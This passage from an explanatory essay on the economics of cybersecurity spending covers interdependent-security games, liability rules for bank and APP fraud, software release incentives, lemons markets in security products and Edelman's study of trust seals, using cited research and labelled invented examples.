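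More recent British research has similar limits. *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK*, published by DSIT, the British government's technology department, estimates that attacks cost businesses £14.7 billion a year. The estimate is based on an average cost of almost £195,000 per significant attack, defined as a successful attack that costs a firm at least £500. KPMG, which produced the estimate, explains in *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* that it avoided a new survey because few firms respond and those that do often know little about the cost of an attack. It used existing data instead, but these include earlier surveys, which may have the same faults.

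The British research also modelled outages that would affect the wider public. The technology news site DIGIT reports an estimate that a three-day failure of online banking would cost between £5.5 million and £231 million. The top of that range is 42 times the bottom, so a regulator could use it to justify either very little extra security or a great deal.

The 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shows how hard it is to separate a firm's own losses from those of others, even when the losses are large enough to appear in national statistics. The fall in British vehicle production after the attack reduced September GDP by 0.17 percent, according to an official answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime*. This figure includes the company's own lost output as well as any losses at other firms. The government also guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan, as RUSI's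 *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* notes. A guarantee transfers risk to taxpayers, but it costs them the full amount only if the borrower repays nothing.

### Why a large external loss may leave only a small gap

A reliable figure for external losses would not be enough to determine how much more a firm should spend. In the worked example, outsiders stand to lose three times as much as the firm, but the best level of spending for society is only about twice the best level for the firm alone. This is because the firm has already removed 86 percent of the risk to protect itself, which also protects outsiders, and further reductions cost more.

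In the next table, the private loss is still $100 million and the external loss is still $300 million. Only the vulnerability and the way spending reduces it vary. The second family of breach functions again uses α = 0.1 per million dollars.

| How spending reduces the risk | Vulnerability | Private optimum | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First family, β = 1 | 50% | $6.1 million | $13.1 million |
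| First family, β = 3 | 50% | $2.5 million | $3.9 million |
| Second family | 50% | $17.9 million | $37.9 million |
| Second family | 95% | $0 | $130 million |
| A single $10 million measure ends the threat | 50% | $10 million | $10 million |

When β is 3, security spending is so productive that it pays the firm to remove about 98 percent of the risk, and the gap shrinks to $1.4 million. In the last row there is no gap, because the firm would otherwise expect to lose $50 million and so pays $10 million to end the threat. This also protects outsiders completely, at no cost to them. Economists call this kind of externality inframarginal because it does not change the best budget, which would be the same even if outsiders' potential loss were ten times larger.

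The row with a vulnerability of 95 percent shows the opposite. The firm still does best to spend nothing, but a budget of $130 million is worthwhile for the firm and outsiders together. That gap is 46 percent of the expected external loss, while the ceiling rises by 37 percent of that loss. The same losses can justify no extra spending or an extra $130 million, depending on how well security works.

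Outsiders can sometimes protect themselves for less than it would cost the firm to protect them. NotPetya did no measurable harm to customers that had five or more suppliers in the affected industry. If keeping a second supplier costs a customer less than preventing an outage would cost the first supplier, the money is better spent on the second supplier. The socially optimal level of security spending for the first supplier is then lower than it would be if its customers had no alternative.

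## When one firm's safety depends on what other firms do

Unlike the appliance maker, many firms can't find their private optimum without knowing about other firms' security, because an attacker may reach them through another firm. The 2013 breach at the American retailer Target involved Fazio Mechanical Services, a small heating and ventilation contractor whose technicians connected to Target's network to maintain its heating system. *Dangerous Games* (Fedele and Roner, 2020), a review of the theory of security spending, gives the two companies as an example of firms that share a network but do not compete.

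Economists call this interdependent security. It usually involves external losses, as when a contractor's weak security hurts its client. Other firms' precautions can also make a firm's own spending more or less worthwhile, so firms may spend too little or too much.

### Three ways that efforts combine

Anderson and Moore retell a story by the economist Jack Hirshleifer in which each family on an island builds part of the flood defences, so the island's safety depends on the laziest family. Hirshleifer compared this with a city under missile attack, whose safety depends on its single best defensive shot. He also studied a third case, in which safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Varian applied all three cases to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*.

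In Varian's model, firm i chooses its effort x_i to maximise

P(F)b_i − c_i x_i

where P is the probability that the shared system works, b_i is what a working system is worth to the firm, and c_i is the cost of a unit of effort. F is the sum of the firms' efforts (total effort), the lowest of them (weakest link) or the highest (best effort).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure would cost firm A $100 million and firm B $25 million, and that the chance of failure is 1/(1 + x), where x is effective spending in millions of dollars. If each firm were on its own, A would spend $9 million and B $4 million. The software examples in the table come from Anderson and Moore.

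| Case | Example | What the firms spend | Chance of failure | Best for both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Testing software for flaws | A $9 million, B nothing | 10% | $10.2 million in total, 9% chance |
| Weakest link | Writing code, where one careless programmer can create a flaw | At most $4 million each | 20% | $6.9 million each, 13% chance |
| Best effort | The work of one security architect | A $9 million, B nothing | 10% | $10.2 million from one firm, 9% chance |

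Under total effort, the firm with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the spending. Once A has spent $9 million, B's first dollar would save B only 25 cents, so B spends nothing and free-rides on A. The result is the same under best effort, because a second, smaller effort adds nothing.

In the weakest-link case, the system is only as secure as the lowest effort, so no firm can free-ride. The firm with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone. A would like more security, but anything it spends above B's $4 million is wasted. If both firms spent $6.9 million, A would gain $4.4 million and B would lose $1.1 million, so A could profitably pay for some of B's security. A large client with a small contractor may be in A's position.

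Adding firms makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a newcomer may have more reason to work on it than the existing firms, but makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a newcomer may have less. Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but better programmers.

Firms that depend on each other's security can still have reason to spend enough. Varian finds that if the firms in a weakest-link system are identical, the level of spending that is best for each firm is also best for society. But the firms may settle on less. In the example, if B spends $2 million, A's best reply is also $2 million, and neither then gains by changing its spending alone. The same is true of any equal amount from zero to $4 million. Varian thinks the firms will probably spend $4 million, since it is the best of these amounts for everyone, and shows that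 they will do so if they choose in turn and can see each other's choices.

### A game with two stable outcomes

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) examines how firms can get stuck at the worse outcome. Its main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but almost all airlines accept bags from other carriers without screening them again. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes at Frankfurt and Heathrow.

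Their game has two identical firms, each of which either invests in security at a cost of c or doesn't. A firm that doesn't invest has a probability p of a breach that starts in its own systems and costs it L. It also has a probability q of passing a breach to the other firm, which then loses L. Investing removes the risk that starts at the firm itself but doesn't protect it against a breach from the other firm.

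Kunreuther and Heal set p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185. The table gives firm 1's expected cost, and firm 2 faces the same choice with the roles swapped.

| | Firm 2 invests | Firm 2 does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 invests | c = 185 | c + qL = 285 |
| Firm 1 does not invest | pL = 200 | pL + (1 − p)qL = 280 |

If firm 2 is secure, firm 1 pays 185 to avoid an expected loss of 200, so it invests. The general condition is c < pL. If firm 2 is not secure, firm 1 does better by not investing, since 280 is less than 285. It would invest only if

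c < p(1 − q)L

which is 180 here. Both investing and neither investing are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. Each firm's expected cost is 185 if both invest and 280 if neither does.

The gap between the two thresholds, 200 and 180, comes from the assumption that a second breach does no further harm. When firm 2 is insecure, security is worth less to firm 1, because a breach from firm 2 might cause the same loss anyway. This assumption fits a plane crash, or the theft of a secret that has no value once it is out, better than it fits outages. If two outages cost twice as much as one, investing always saves firm 1 pL, whatever firm 2 does, and the only remaining problem is the ordinary one that each firm ignores the losses its breaches cause the other.

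The firms' problem depends on the cost of security. Below 180, both invest. Between 200 and 280, each firm does better by not investing whatever the other does, although both would gain if both invested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise from one firm to invest would not persuade the other to do so. At 185, each firm will invest if it is confident that the other will. If neither is investing, a rule requiring both to do so would save each of them 95. A fine of slightly more than 5 for not investing would also make both invest, so neither would have to pay it.

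Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could do the same job if its members refused bags from airlines that don't screen them. A similar coordination problem could arise among AI developers whose security promises depend on what their rivals do.

The problem becomes much worse in a large network if one breach can spread to every firm. Unlike a bomb, which can destroy only one plane, a virus can damage every computer it reaches. The next table uses Kunreuther and Heal's formulas, with the same values of p, q and L, to show the most that a firm would pay for security if no other firm had any.

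| Number of firms | Airline baggage | Computer network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 180 |
| 10 | 181 | 77 |
| 50 | 181 | 1 |

For computers the threshold is p(1 − q)^(n−1)L, where n is the number of firms, so it approaches zero as the network grows. A firm would still pay up to 200 for security if all the others were secure. With ten firms and a security cost of 185, each firm pays 185 if all invest and expects to lose 690 if none do.

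### How one firm can tip the others

*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the game to firms that differ from one another. In one example, three firms share a computer network, and an infection would cost each of them 1,000. Without security, firms 1 and 2 each have a 10 percent chance of catching a virus and spreading it to the others, and firm 3 has a 50 percent chance. Security costs 85 each for firms 1 and 2, and it is too expensive for firm 3 to buy.

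While nobody invests, security is worth only 45 (100 × 0.9 × 0.5) to firm 1, because the other two firms may infect it anyway. If firm 3 invests, the figure doubles to 90, which is more than the cost of 85. The same is true for firm 2, so firms 1 and 2 both invest. Economists call this tipping, because a change by one firm moves the whole group from one equilibrium to another.

If firm 3 invests, the expected cost to firms 1 and 2 falls from 595 to 85 each. Together they could pay firm 3 nearly 1,020 to invest and still be better off, though each would prefer the other to pay.

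The change can also spread in steps. If firm 2's security cost 95 instead of 85, firm 3's investment would at first lead only firm 1 to invest. Once firm 1 was secure too, security would be worth 100 to firm 2, so firm 2 would also invest.

When each firm is equally likely to infect any of the others, the smallest group whose investment in security can lead the rest to invest is made up of the firms that impose the largest losses on others. According to *Modeling Interdependent Risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007), this group is also the cheapest to persuade. A regulator could therefore concentrate on a few firms, but it would need to know how breaches spread between firms.

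### When protection sends attackers elsewhere

In the cases so far, one firm's security makes its neighbours safer, but it can also put them in more danger. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a burglar alarm with a sign outside, which may send the burglar to another house.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten identical houses face one burglar, who will steal $10,000 from a house without an alarm if any house lacks one. An alarm costs $2,000. If nobody has an alarm, each household expects to lose $1,000, so none buys one. Now suppose insurers require six households to install alarms. The other four each face a one-in-four chance of burglary, an expected loss of $2,500, so they buy alarms too. Tipping has made the households spend too much, $20,000 in total to prevent a $10,000 theft, and none will give up its alarm because it would then be the only target.

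Hidden protection has the opposite effect. Thieves can't tell which cars contain LoJack, a device for recovering stolen cars, so they can't target only the cars without it. Each device makes stealing any car riskier, which also benefits owners who don't have one.

*Network Security and Contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2013) studies an attacker who can see every firm's security and chooses the target where an attack will do the most damage. A firm that spends more shifts the attack to other parts of the network. In this model, firms always spend too much in some networks where all firms have similar positions, under certain conditions on the cost of security.

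They also show that firms can overspend when attacks are random. Suppose a central firm is linked to four others that aren't linked to each other. An attack starts at one of the five at random and spreads to every unprotected firm it can reach. In this example, again with invented numbers, an infection costs a firm 100 and complete protection costs 30. The best arrangement is to protect only the central firm, which costs 30 and leaves an expected loss of 80, for a total of 110.

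But in another equilibrium, the four outer firms buy protection and the central firm doesn't. Without protection, each outer firm would have a 40 percent chance of infection, so protection is worth 40 to it. The central firm can no longer catch anything from the others, so protection is worth only 20 to it. The group spends 120 and expects to lose 20, for a total of 140. There are fewer infections than in the best arrangement, but the firms spend too much on security and protect the wrong firms.

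### When to expect too little and when too much

Acemoglu and colleagues find that firms always underinvest when attacks are random, all firms have similar positions in the network and all choose the same level of security. They find the same for tree-shaped networks, which have no loops, if the cost of extra protection rises steeply enough. In both cases each firm ignores the benefit to its neighbours, and other firms don't overcompensate when one neglects its security.

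Low spending doesn't necessarily leave firms poorly protected. In Fedele and Roner's model, a neighbour's spending partly replaces a firm's own. Suppose a breach would cause a loss of $100 million, and each dollar a neighbour spends protects the firm half as well as a dollar of its own. A firm alone would spend $9 million and face a 10 percent chance of a breach. With ten connected firms, each spends only $1.6 million and faces the same chance. The social optimum is $4.1 million each, which would cut that chance to about 4 percent.

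Firms are more likely to overinvest when attackers can compare possible victims and move to an easier one, but they do not always do so. Fedele and Roner describe a model by Dziubiński and Goyal in which firms face such an attacker but find security worthwhile only if enough others buy it, so they may all go without. Heal and Kunreuther add that diversion can make it easier for investment by some firms to tip the others into investing, since firms that remain unprotected become more likely targets. A moderate amount of diversion may therefore correct some of the underinvestment that contagion causes.

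Most of the results above are theoretical, and there is little direct evidence on which effect is larger for information security. In 2020 Fedele and Roner described empirical work on firms' security spending as at an early stage, probably because data are scarce.

The best measurements come from car theft. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that in high-crime areas, each additional LoJack, a hidden device for tracking stolen cars, brought society benefits of up to 15 times its cost, according to Kunreuther and Heal. Buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit. Anderson and Moore report that car theft fell sharply in a city once enough owners had the device. These findings support the prediction that people underinvest in hidden protection, but they concern car owners and thieves rather than firms and hackers.

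Anderson and Moore also describe internet security technologies that are useful only if many organisations adopt them, so each organisation waits for the others. SSH and IPsec, two security technologies that did spread widely, were useful within a single firm from the start. This fits the theory of tipping, but two successful cases are weak evidence for it.

Kunreuther and Heal's game and the burglar alarm example both predict that firms will spend more on security when their neighbours do, but in the burglar alarm example the spending is wasteful. To tell which applies, researchers would need to know whether a firm's extra spending makes breaches at its neighbours less common or more common.

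## When the party able to prevent a breach does not pay for it

The people whose hijacked devices disrupted Dyn in 2016 had no dealings with the websites they harmed, but a breach can also involve parties who deal with each other, such as a bank and its customers, a software company and its buyers, or a firm and its managers. A contract, the law or the terms of a job then settles in advance who pays for a breach, and that may be the party least able to prevent it. Economists call these incentives misaligned, because one party can prevent a loss and another bears it. Moore's *Introducing the Economics of Cybersecurity* gives the example of medical records. Hospital directors and insurance companies buy the systems that hold the records with costs, accounts and research in mind, but patients suffer if the records leak.

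Unlike strangers, these parties can bargain. A customer could in principle demand better protection, or a lower price for going without it. Any explanation of misaligned incentives must therefore include a reason why bargaining doesn't solve the problem.

### When a contract is enough

The party able to prevent a breach sometimes does pay for it, so whether incentives are misaligned depends on who pays under the contract, not simply on whose data would leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm hires a contractor to run its payroll. Breaches at the contractor cost the client $5 million a year on average, and $1 million a year of extra security would prevent $4 million of that. If the contract leaves all losses with the client, the contractor gains nothing by spending the $1 million. But the client can offer $2 million more a year for a contract that requires the extra security. The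 client then gains $2 million a year and the contractor gains $1 million. This requires no new law, only courts that will enforce the contract.

In the Cato Institute's *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, the law professor Douglas Lichtman gives two conditions for this kind of solution: the party who causes the harm must be easy to identify and able to pay for it, and bargaining must be cheap. Insurance against computer fraud comes close to meeting them. According to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security*, banks that wanted such insurance in the early 1990s usually had to let an insurer-approved firm inspect their systems. The insurer could refuse to cover a careless bank, though it could not run the bank's security.

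A contract can also fail because people ignore it. Banks in the Visa and Mastercard cash-machine networks were supposed to use security modules, sealed computers that hide PINs from programmers, so that a programmer at one bank could not learn the PINs of another bank's customers. For *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson (1993) asked salesmen how many modules they had sold. At least 1,000 American member banks processed their own transactions, but only 300 processing centres had installed a module by late 1990.

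### How British and American banks handled disputed withdrawals

Bank customers were in a much weaker position than the payroll client. The American rule that made banks prove their case began with Dorothy Judd, who denied making several cash-machine withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account. Citibank argued she must have made them. The judge held that treating the bank's systems as infallible put "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was committing fraud.

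British banks insisted that money could leave an account only if someone used the customer's own card and PIN. When customers complained, the banks told them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. Large companies, by contrast, employed staff to check their accounts, demanded a voucher for any unexplained debit, and got a refund when the bank could not produce one.

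In Anderson's account, what followed in Britain was mostly carelessness. A bank clerk in Hastings issued himself an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. When she complained, the bank didn't believe her, and the theft was discovered only because the clerk confessed. Other thieves watched people enter their PINs, picked up discarded receipts and copied the account numbers onto blank cards. A thief had already used this method in New York, but the British bank that was the main victim did not stop printing full account numbers on receipts until mid-1992, after Anderson had repeated the fraud on television.

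The banks also could not learn from fraud, because branch staff turned complainants away, which left nobody with central records that would have shown a pattern. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two in three million cash-machine transactions. Pressure from a lawsuit raised that figure in stages to one in 34,000, about 44 times as high. Anderson guessed that the rate was one in 10,000.

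Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people who are shielded from a loss take less care to prevent it. Moral hazard alone does not explain why the careless banks spent more on security. Anderson recalls that this still puzzled him in 2000, when Varian suggested moral hazard as the answer. Anderson's 1994 paper had already given the rest of the explanation. British banks bought security modules so that they could point to them when fighting customers' claims. American banks could gain only the protection the modules actually gave, and most saw little point in buying them. In high-risk cities they installed cameras, which could settle a dispute. False claims by customers cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

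Some of the low American spending was poor judgement, however. Anderson's 1993 paper counts the missing modules as a weakness, because without them a programmer could find the secret key that generates every customer's PIN. The two countries also differed in ways other than their liability rules, and Anderson gathered much of his British evidence while advising customers in court. The cases are good evidence that liability affected how banks treated complaints and what kind of security they bought, but weaker evidence of how much fraud it caused.

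### How firms shift losses onto customers

Anderson calls passing such losses to someone else "liability dumping", and new technology can make it easier. In most countries a forged signature on a cheque has no legal force, so a bank cannot use its terms to make the customer pay. But when banks moved online, some wrote contracts that made anyone who accepted a password liable for every transaction the bank said had used it. *International Comparison of Bank Fraud Reimbursement* (Becker, Hutchings and colleagues, 2016) describes this history and examines the terms of 30 banks in 25 countries. Many of the rules for customers were too vague to follow. HSBC told British customers to keep their security details unique to the bank, although the banks' own trade association had earlier advised people to use one PIN for all their cards. In a test of 151 people in Germany, Britain and the United States,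 only 35 percent fully understood the terms. A customer who breaks an unclear rule may lose the right to a refund, which gives the bank less reason to prevent fraud.

A reader commenting on *Eliminating Externalities in Financial Security* (2009), a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, objected that it should not matter who is liable as long as the rule is clear. If customers bore the losses, the reader argued, banks would compete for them by offering better security. That would work if customers could compare banks' security and if some bank offered better terms. Neither condition held for British cash-machine users, because the banks all claimed that their systems were infallible.

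### Why software companies release first and repair later

Software buyers face similar terms, as licences commonly exclude the seller's liability for losses. Anderson also describes software houses that made clients sign off every tiny change to a specification, largely to make it harder for them to sue. The trade journalist George Anderson, in *Retailers Try To Plug Leaks, Limit Liability*, quotes a Verizon Wireless website that made users accept "all risk and liability", including the risk of a security breach.

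Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company can release a program now or spend six months testing it first. Waiting would cost it $30 million in profit, because customers who start with a rival's program will rarely switch. Testing would prevent $100 million of expected losses, of which $95 million would fall on buyers and $5 million on the company, in repairs and lost goodwill. The company releases the program now, since waiting would mean giving up $30 million to save $5 million. If it had to pay for the buyers' losses too, it would wait.

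The buyers would gain $95 million from the testing, so together they could pay the company to wait. But thousands of buyers would have to agree on who pays what, and each could leave the others to pay. They also can't easily tell a well-tested program from a bad one. Releasing the program untested is better for the buyers too if going six months without it would cost them more than $100 million.

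The pressure is greatest for a company that sells a platform, such as an operating system, on which other companies' programs run. Anderson explains that users want the platform with the most programs, and programmers write for the platform with the most users, so a small early lead can grow until one company holds most of the market. To get that lead, a company has to please programmers. Strict security makes their work harder, so the company leaves it out or makes it easy to bypass. Windows 95 had little security, and although Windows NT had access controls, most programs ran with privileges that made the controls irrelevant. Anderson considers the attitude "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in such markets.

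Anderson and Moore expect a company to provide too little security early on. Once it dominates its market, they expect it to add security, perhaps more than users need, in a form that makes leaving the platform harder.

### Managers who may be gone before the breach

A firm can spend less on security than would be best even for the firm itself, because the manager who sets the budget and the firm's owners count different losses. Suppose a measure costs $1 million this year and would prevent $600,000 of expected losses in each of the next five years, for a net gain of $2 million. A manager who expects to leave after two years counts only $1.2 million of the benefit. If half of the breaches in those two years would go unnoticed, the manager can expect blame for only $600,000 of losses, which is less than the measure costs, and so rejects it.

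Undetected breaches are a particular problem when secrets are stolen. A company can go on using its designs after a rival has copied them, which is why Moore considers industrial espionage hard to detect. The company could hold back part of a manager's bonus for several years, but a theft that nobody discovers would not reduce the bonus.

There is more evidence that managers avoid blame than that they ignore losses that will come after they leave the job. Anderson describes a bank that required two people to handle unissued cards and PINs. A protégé of the deputy managing director abolished the rule to cut costs, and losses rose tenfold. Managers in the affected departments kept quiet to protect their careers. The losses came while those managers were still there, so the case provides little evidence about whether managers ignore later ones.

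Fear of blame can also raise spending without improving security. Anderson observes that managers often buy products they know are inferior from well-known suppliers because they are unlikely to be fired for it. They hire large consultancies for the same reason.

### Making the party best able to prevent the loss pay for it

The usual remedy is to make the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider, pay for the loss. Suppose fraud costs $10 million a year. A bank could halve it by spending $1 million on monitoring, while customers would need $8 million worth of equipment and time to do the same. If the bank bears the losses, it spends $1 million to save $5 million. If customers bear them, they do nothing, because they would spend $8 million to save $5 million.

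Lichtman adds that liability can be useful even when the party that pays can't make an activity safer. A retailer that must pay for its drivers' accidents will charge more for deliveries and make fewer of them.

Britain recently tried this remedy on authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending them money. Since October 2024 banks have had to refund victims up to £85,000 unless the customer was grossly negligent, and the sending and receiving banks share the liability. Losses on the payment system that the rule covers then fell by about 21 percent, or £73 million a year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026), which summarises an evaluation commissioned by the regulator. That evaluation, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), concludes that the refund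 rule was a significant reason for banks' new precautions, but not the only one.

UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports instead that APP losses rose 19 percent in 2025 (LBC, *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year*) and a further 22 percent in the first half of 2026 (The Paypers, *UK Finance*). But its figures include losses that the refund rule does not cover, and they date each fraud by when the bank closes the claim. The evaluation uses the date of the payment, so it may miss recent scams that victims haven't yet noticed. Both sets of figures are consistent with the rule having reduced the fraud it covered while fraud as a whole kept growing.

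Banks also dispute that they are always the least-cost avoiders. UK Finance reports that 58 percent of APP cases in early 2026 began online and another 16 percent through phone networks, and it wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost of prevention. Banks would gain from that, but they may be right that a website can remove a fraudulent advertisement more cheaply than a bank can spot the resulting payments.

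### Where moving liability fails

Liability has little effect if the victim has to prove what went wrong and can't. In Trondheim, Norway, a thief took bank cards from university offices and withdrew 18,000 kroner, although the cards' limits should have stopped the withdrawals at 11,000. Anderson took this as evidence of a software fault. But a victim could not show whether the fault lay in the card, the reader, the network or the branch, and the banks refused to refund more than the 7,000 kroner above the limit. Making the bank prove its case solves the problem when only one bank could be to blame, but it helps less when the victim's stolen details could have come from any of five companies.

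Liability also has little effect on a party that can't pay. Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets would owe its customers $500 million after a breach. With a vulnerability of 50 percent and the first family of breach functions used earlier (α = 1 per million dollars and β = 1), a firm able to pay the whole sum would spend $14.8 million on security. The firm with $50 million can lose only that amount, so it would spend $4 million, and the probability of a breach would be 10 percent instead of about 3 percent.

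Most people who write viruses could never pay for the damage, which can run to billions of dollars. Simpson Thacher, an American law firm, warned that victims might therefore sue the owners of the networks that attackers misused. In *Managing Online Security Risks*, Varian (2000) thought some liability of this kind would be useful, because it would have given universities more reason to secure the computers that attackers used to shut down Yahoo.

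Refunds can also make victims less careful. Lichtman considers this almost inevitable when liability moves to someone else, and worries that internet users would neglect their virus protection if their service providers had to pay for infections. To limit this problem, the British rule excludes refunds for gross negligence and lets banks withhold up to £100 of each claim. Banks rejected only 3 percent of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). In The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*, the consumer group Which? cites the scheme's first-year figures, including the same rejection rate, as proof that refunds have not made people irresponsible. But a low rejection rate may only mean that gross negligence is hard to prove. The number of scams is a better guide, because careless customers should be easier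 to trick. Scams fell by about 35,000 a year, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), although banks' new precautions could have hidden some increase in carelessness.

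## What firms do not know about threats, losses and products

A firm that had to pay for every loss it could prevent would want to spend the right amount on security, but it would still have to work out that amount. The Gordon–Loeb model treats the figures needed for this calculation as known, but real firms know little about them.

Firms struggle to judge how likely an attack is because attackers hide their plans and change them. When British banks began to require PINs for card payments, they correctly expected fraud in shops to fall. But criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present. Moore and Anderson report that losses there exceeded the banks' forecasts. The cost of a breach is also hard to estimate, since serious breaches are rare and their victims say little about them. Buyers have trouble judging a product's quality because the seller knows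 more about it than they do.

### Why good security products can disappear from the market

The economist George Akerlof described this last problem in 1970, using the example of second-hand cars. Economists call such a market a "market for lemons", after the American slang for bad cars. Moore and Anderson think the model fits many markets for security products. For example, a firm can see when an intrusion alarm goes off, but not how many intruders the alarm has missed.

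Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the alarms on sale are good and half are weak. A good alarm prevents $100,000 of losses and costs $70,000 to make. A weak one prevents $20,000 and costs $10,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average benefit, $60,000, so the makers of good alarms would lose money on every sale and leave the market. Once buyers realise that only weak alarms remain, they will pay no more than $20,000. Nobody makes good alarms, even though each would prevent $30,000 more in losses than it costs to make. Moore and Anderson add that sellers in such a market invest in marketing rather than engineering.

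The buyers in this example spend little on security because that is the best choice for them given what is on sale. With better information, the best amount for them to spend would be higher. A buyer who believes the advertising may instead spend too much, paying $100,000 for protection worth $20,000.

Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, most of them security chiefs at large organisations, for *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*. Of the security chiefs, 85 percent said they had as much information as they needed when choosing a product. Most used reports from the research company Gartner to narrow the field, and many larger firms then tried out the finalists on their own networks. The chiefs particularly valued the opinions of their counterparts at other firms. A trial shows whether a product works with a firm's systems and whether its staff can use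 it, but it reveals less about how the product would perform against a skilled intruder. Their counterparts have the same difficulty judging this, so the chiefs' confidence is weak evidence that they have avoided the lemons problem.

### When a certificate marks the worse websites

Buyers could instead rely on certificates from an outside body, but these are informative only if good products are more likely to have them than bad ones. Moore and Anderson write that companies have repeatedly gamed the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products.

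*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested two certificates for websites. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, charged sites up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal they could display. BBBOnLine offered a similar seal with stricter checks. Edelman used SiteAdvisor's data on about half a million popular sites. He served on the company's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

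| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. About 0.38 percent of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17 percent of trustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw it should have trusted the site less. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

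Economists call this adverse selection, because the certificate attracted the applicants who deserved it least. TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites said about themselves. It received 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and the time of the study, and concluded that none required a site to change anything. Edelman suggests that a weak seal can survive because consumers learn slowly, so later members benefit from the reputation of earlier ones. None of the 61 sites TRUSTe had certified by July 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4 percent of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006 were, though Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.

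TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding when an early version of the study appeared. It replied that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. Both statements are compatible with certified sites being worse than average, if the applicants were bad enough to begin with.

BBBOnLine's better result is uncertain because it depends on only three untrustworthy sites. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for the BBBOnLine seal was negative, though not statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't show that stricter checks solved the problem.

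SiteAdvisor's tests measured junk mail and unwanted software, not how well a site resisted intruders, so the results may not apply to certificates that firms use to choose suppliers. Those certificates could still fail in the same way if the certifier accepts applicants' claims without checking them. Such failures matter more as firms depend more on suppliers. In interviews for Cambridge Judge Business School's *Beyond the firewall* (2026), supplier risk emerged as a top priority for those who govern organisations.

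### Why missing data can push spending either way

A firm that judges its risk by the breaches it has noticed will underestimate that risk if some go unnoticed, which is especially likely with espionage. A firm that relies on exaggerated reports of other people's losses will overestimate its risk. The next table compares the two errors for a database with a true vulnerability of 20 percent and a possible loss of $100 million. The example uses invented numbers and the first family of breach functions, with α = 1 per million dollars and β = 1. One firm notices only a quarter of thefts and so puts its vulnerability at 5 percent. The other believes a breach would cost $400 million.

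| What the firm believes | Security spending | True expected loss that remains | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability is 5% | $1.2 million | $8.9 million | $10.2 million |
| The correct figures | $3.5 million | $4.5 million | $7.9 million |
| The loss is $400 million | $7.9 million | $2.2 million | $10.2 million |

Rounding makes some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts. With this breach function, underestimating the risk fourfold costs exactly as much as overestimating it fourfold.

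Uncertainty can also lead a firm to spend more or less when the firm knows that it is uncertain. In Böhme and Moore's model, described earlier, a firm does not know its weakest point. If it has only one chance to protect itself, it covers more of its weak points when its uncertainty is moderate. If the uncertainty is great enough, it protects none, because it can't tell where the money would help.

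A firm can't easily correct its estimates by looking at other firms. Gordon and colleagues studied four companies that had suffered major breaches: Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase. They found that before a serious breach, companies disclose very little about their security risks, and mostly in standard wording. Governments may know of attacks that firms don't, and some of the security chiefs in Moore, Dynes and Chang's study held security clearances so that officials could brief them.

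Many published loss figures come from surveys, which tend to produce overestimates. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why a few answers can determine the result. If researchers survey 1,000 people and scale up the answers to a population of 200 million, they multiply every reported dollar by 200,000. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 then adds $10 billion to the national total. Errors do not cancel out, because people can overstate their losses by any amount but cannot report a loss below zero. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 4,900 people on identity theft and estimated total losses of $15.6 billion. It had discarded two doubtful answers that would have added $37.3 billion.

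The problem is worse when victims are few and their losses very unequal. Florêncio and Herley describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the worst-hit fraction P of victims bears a share

W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

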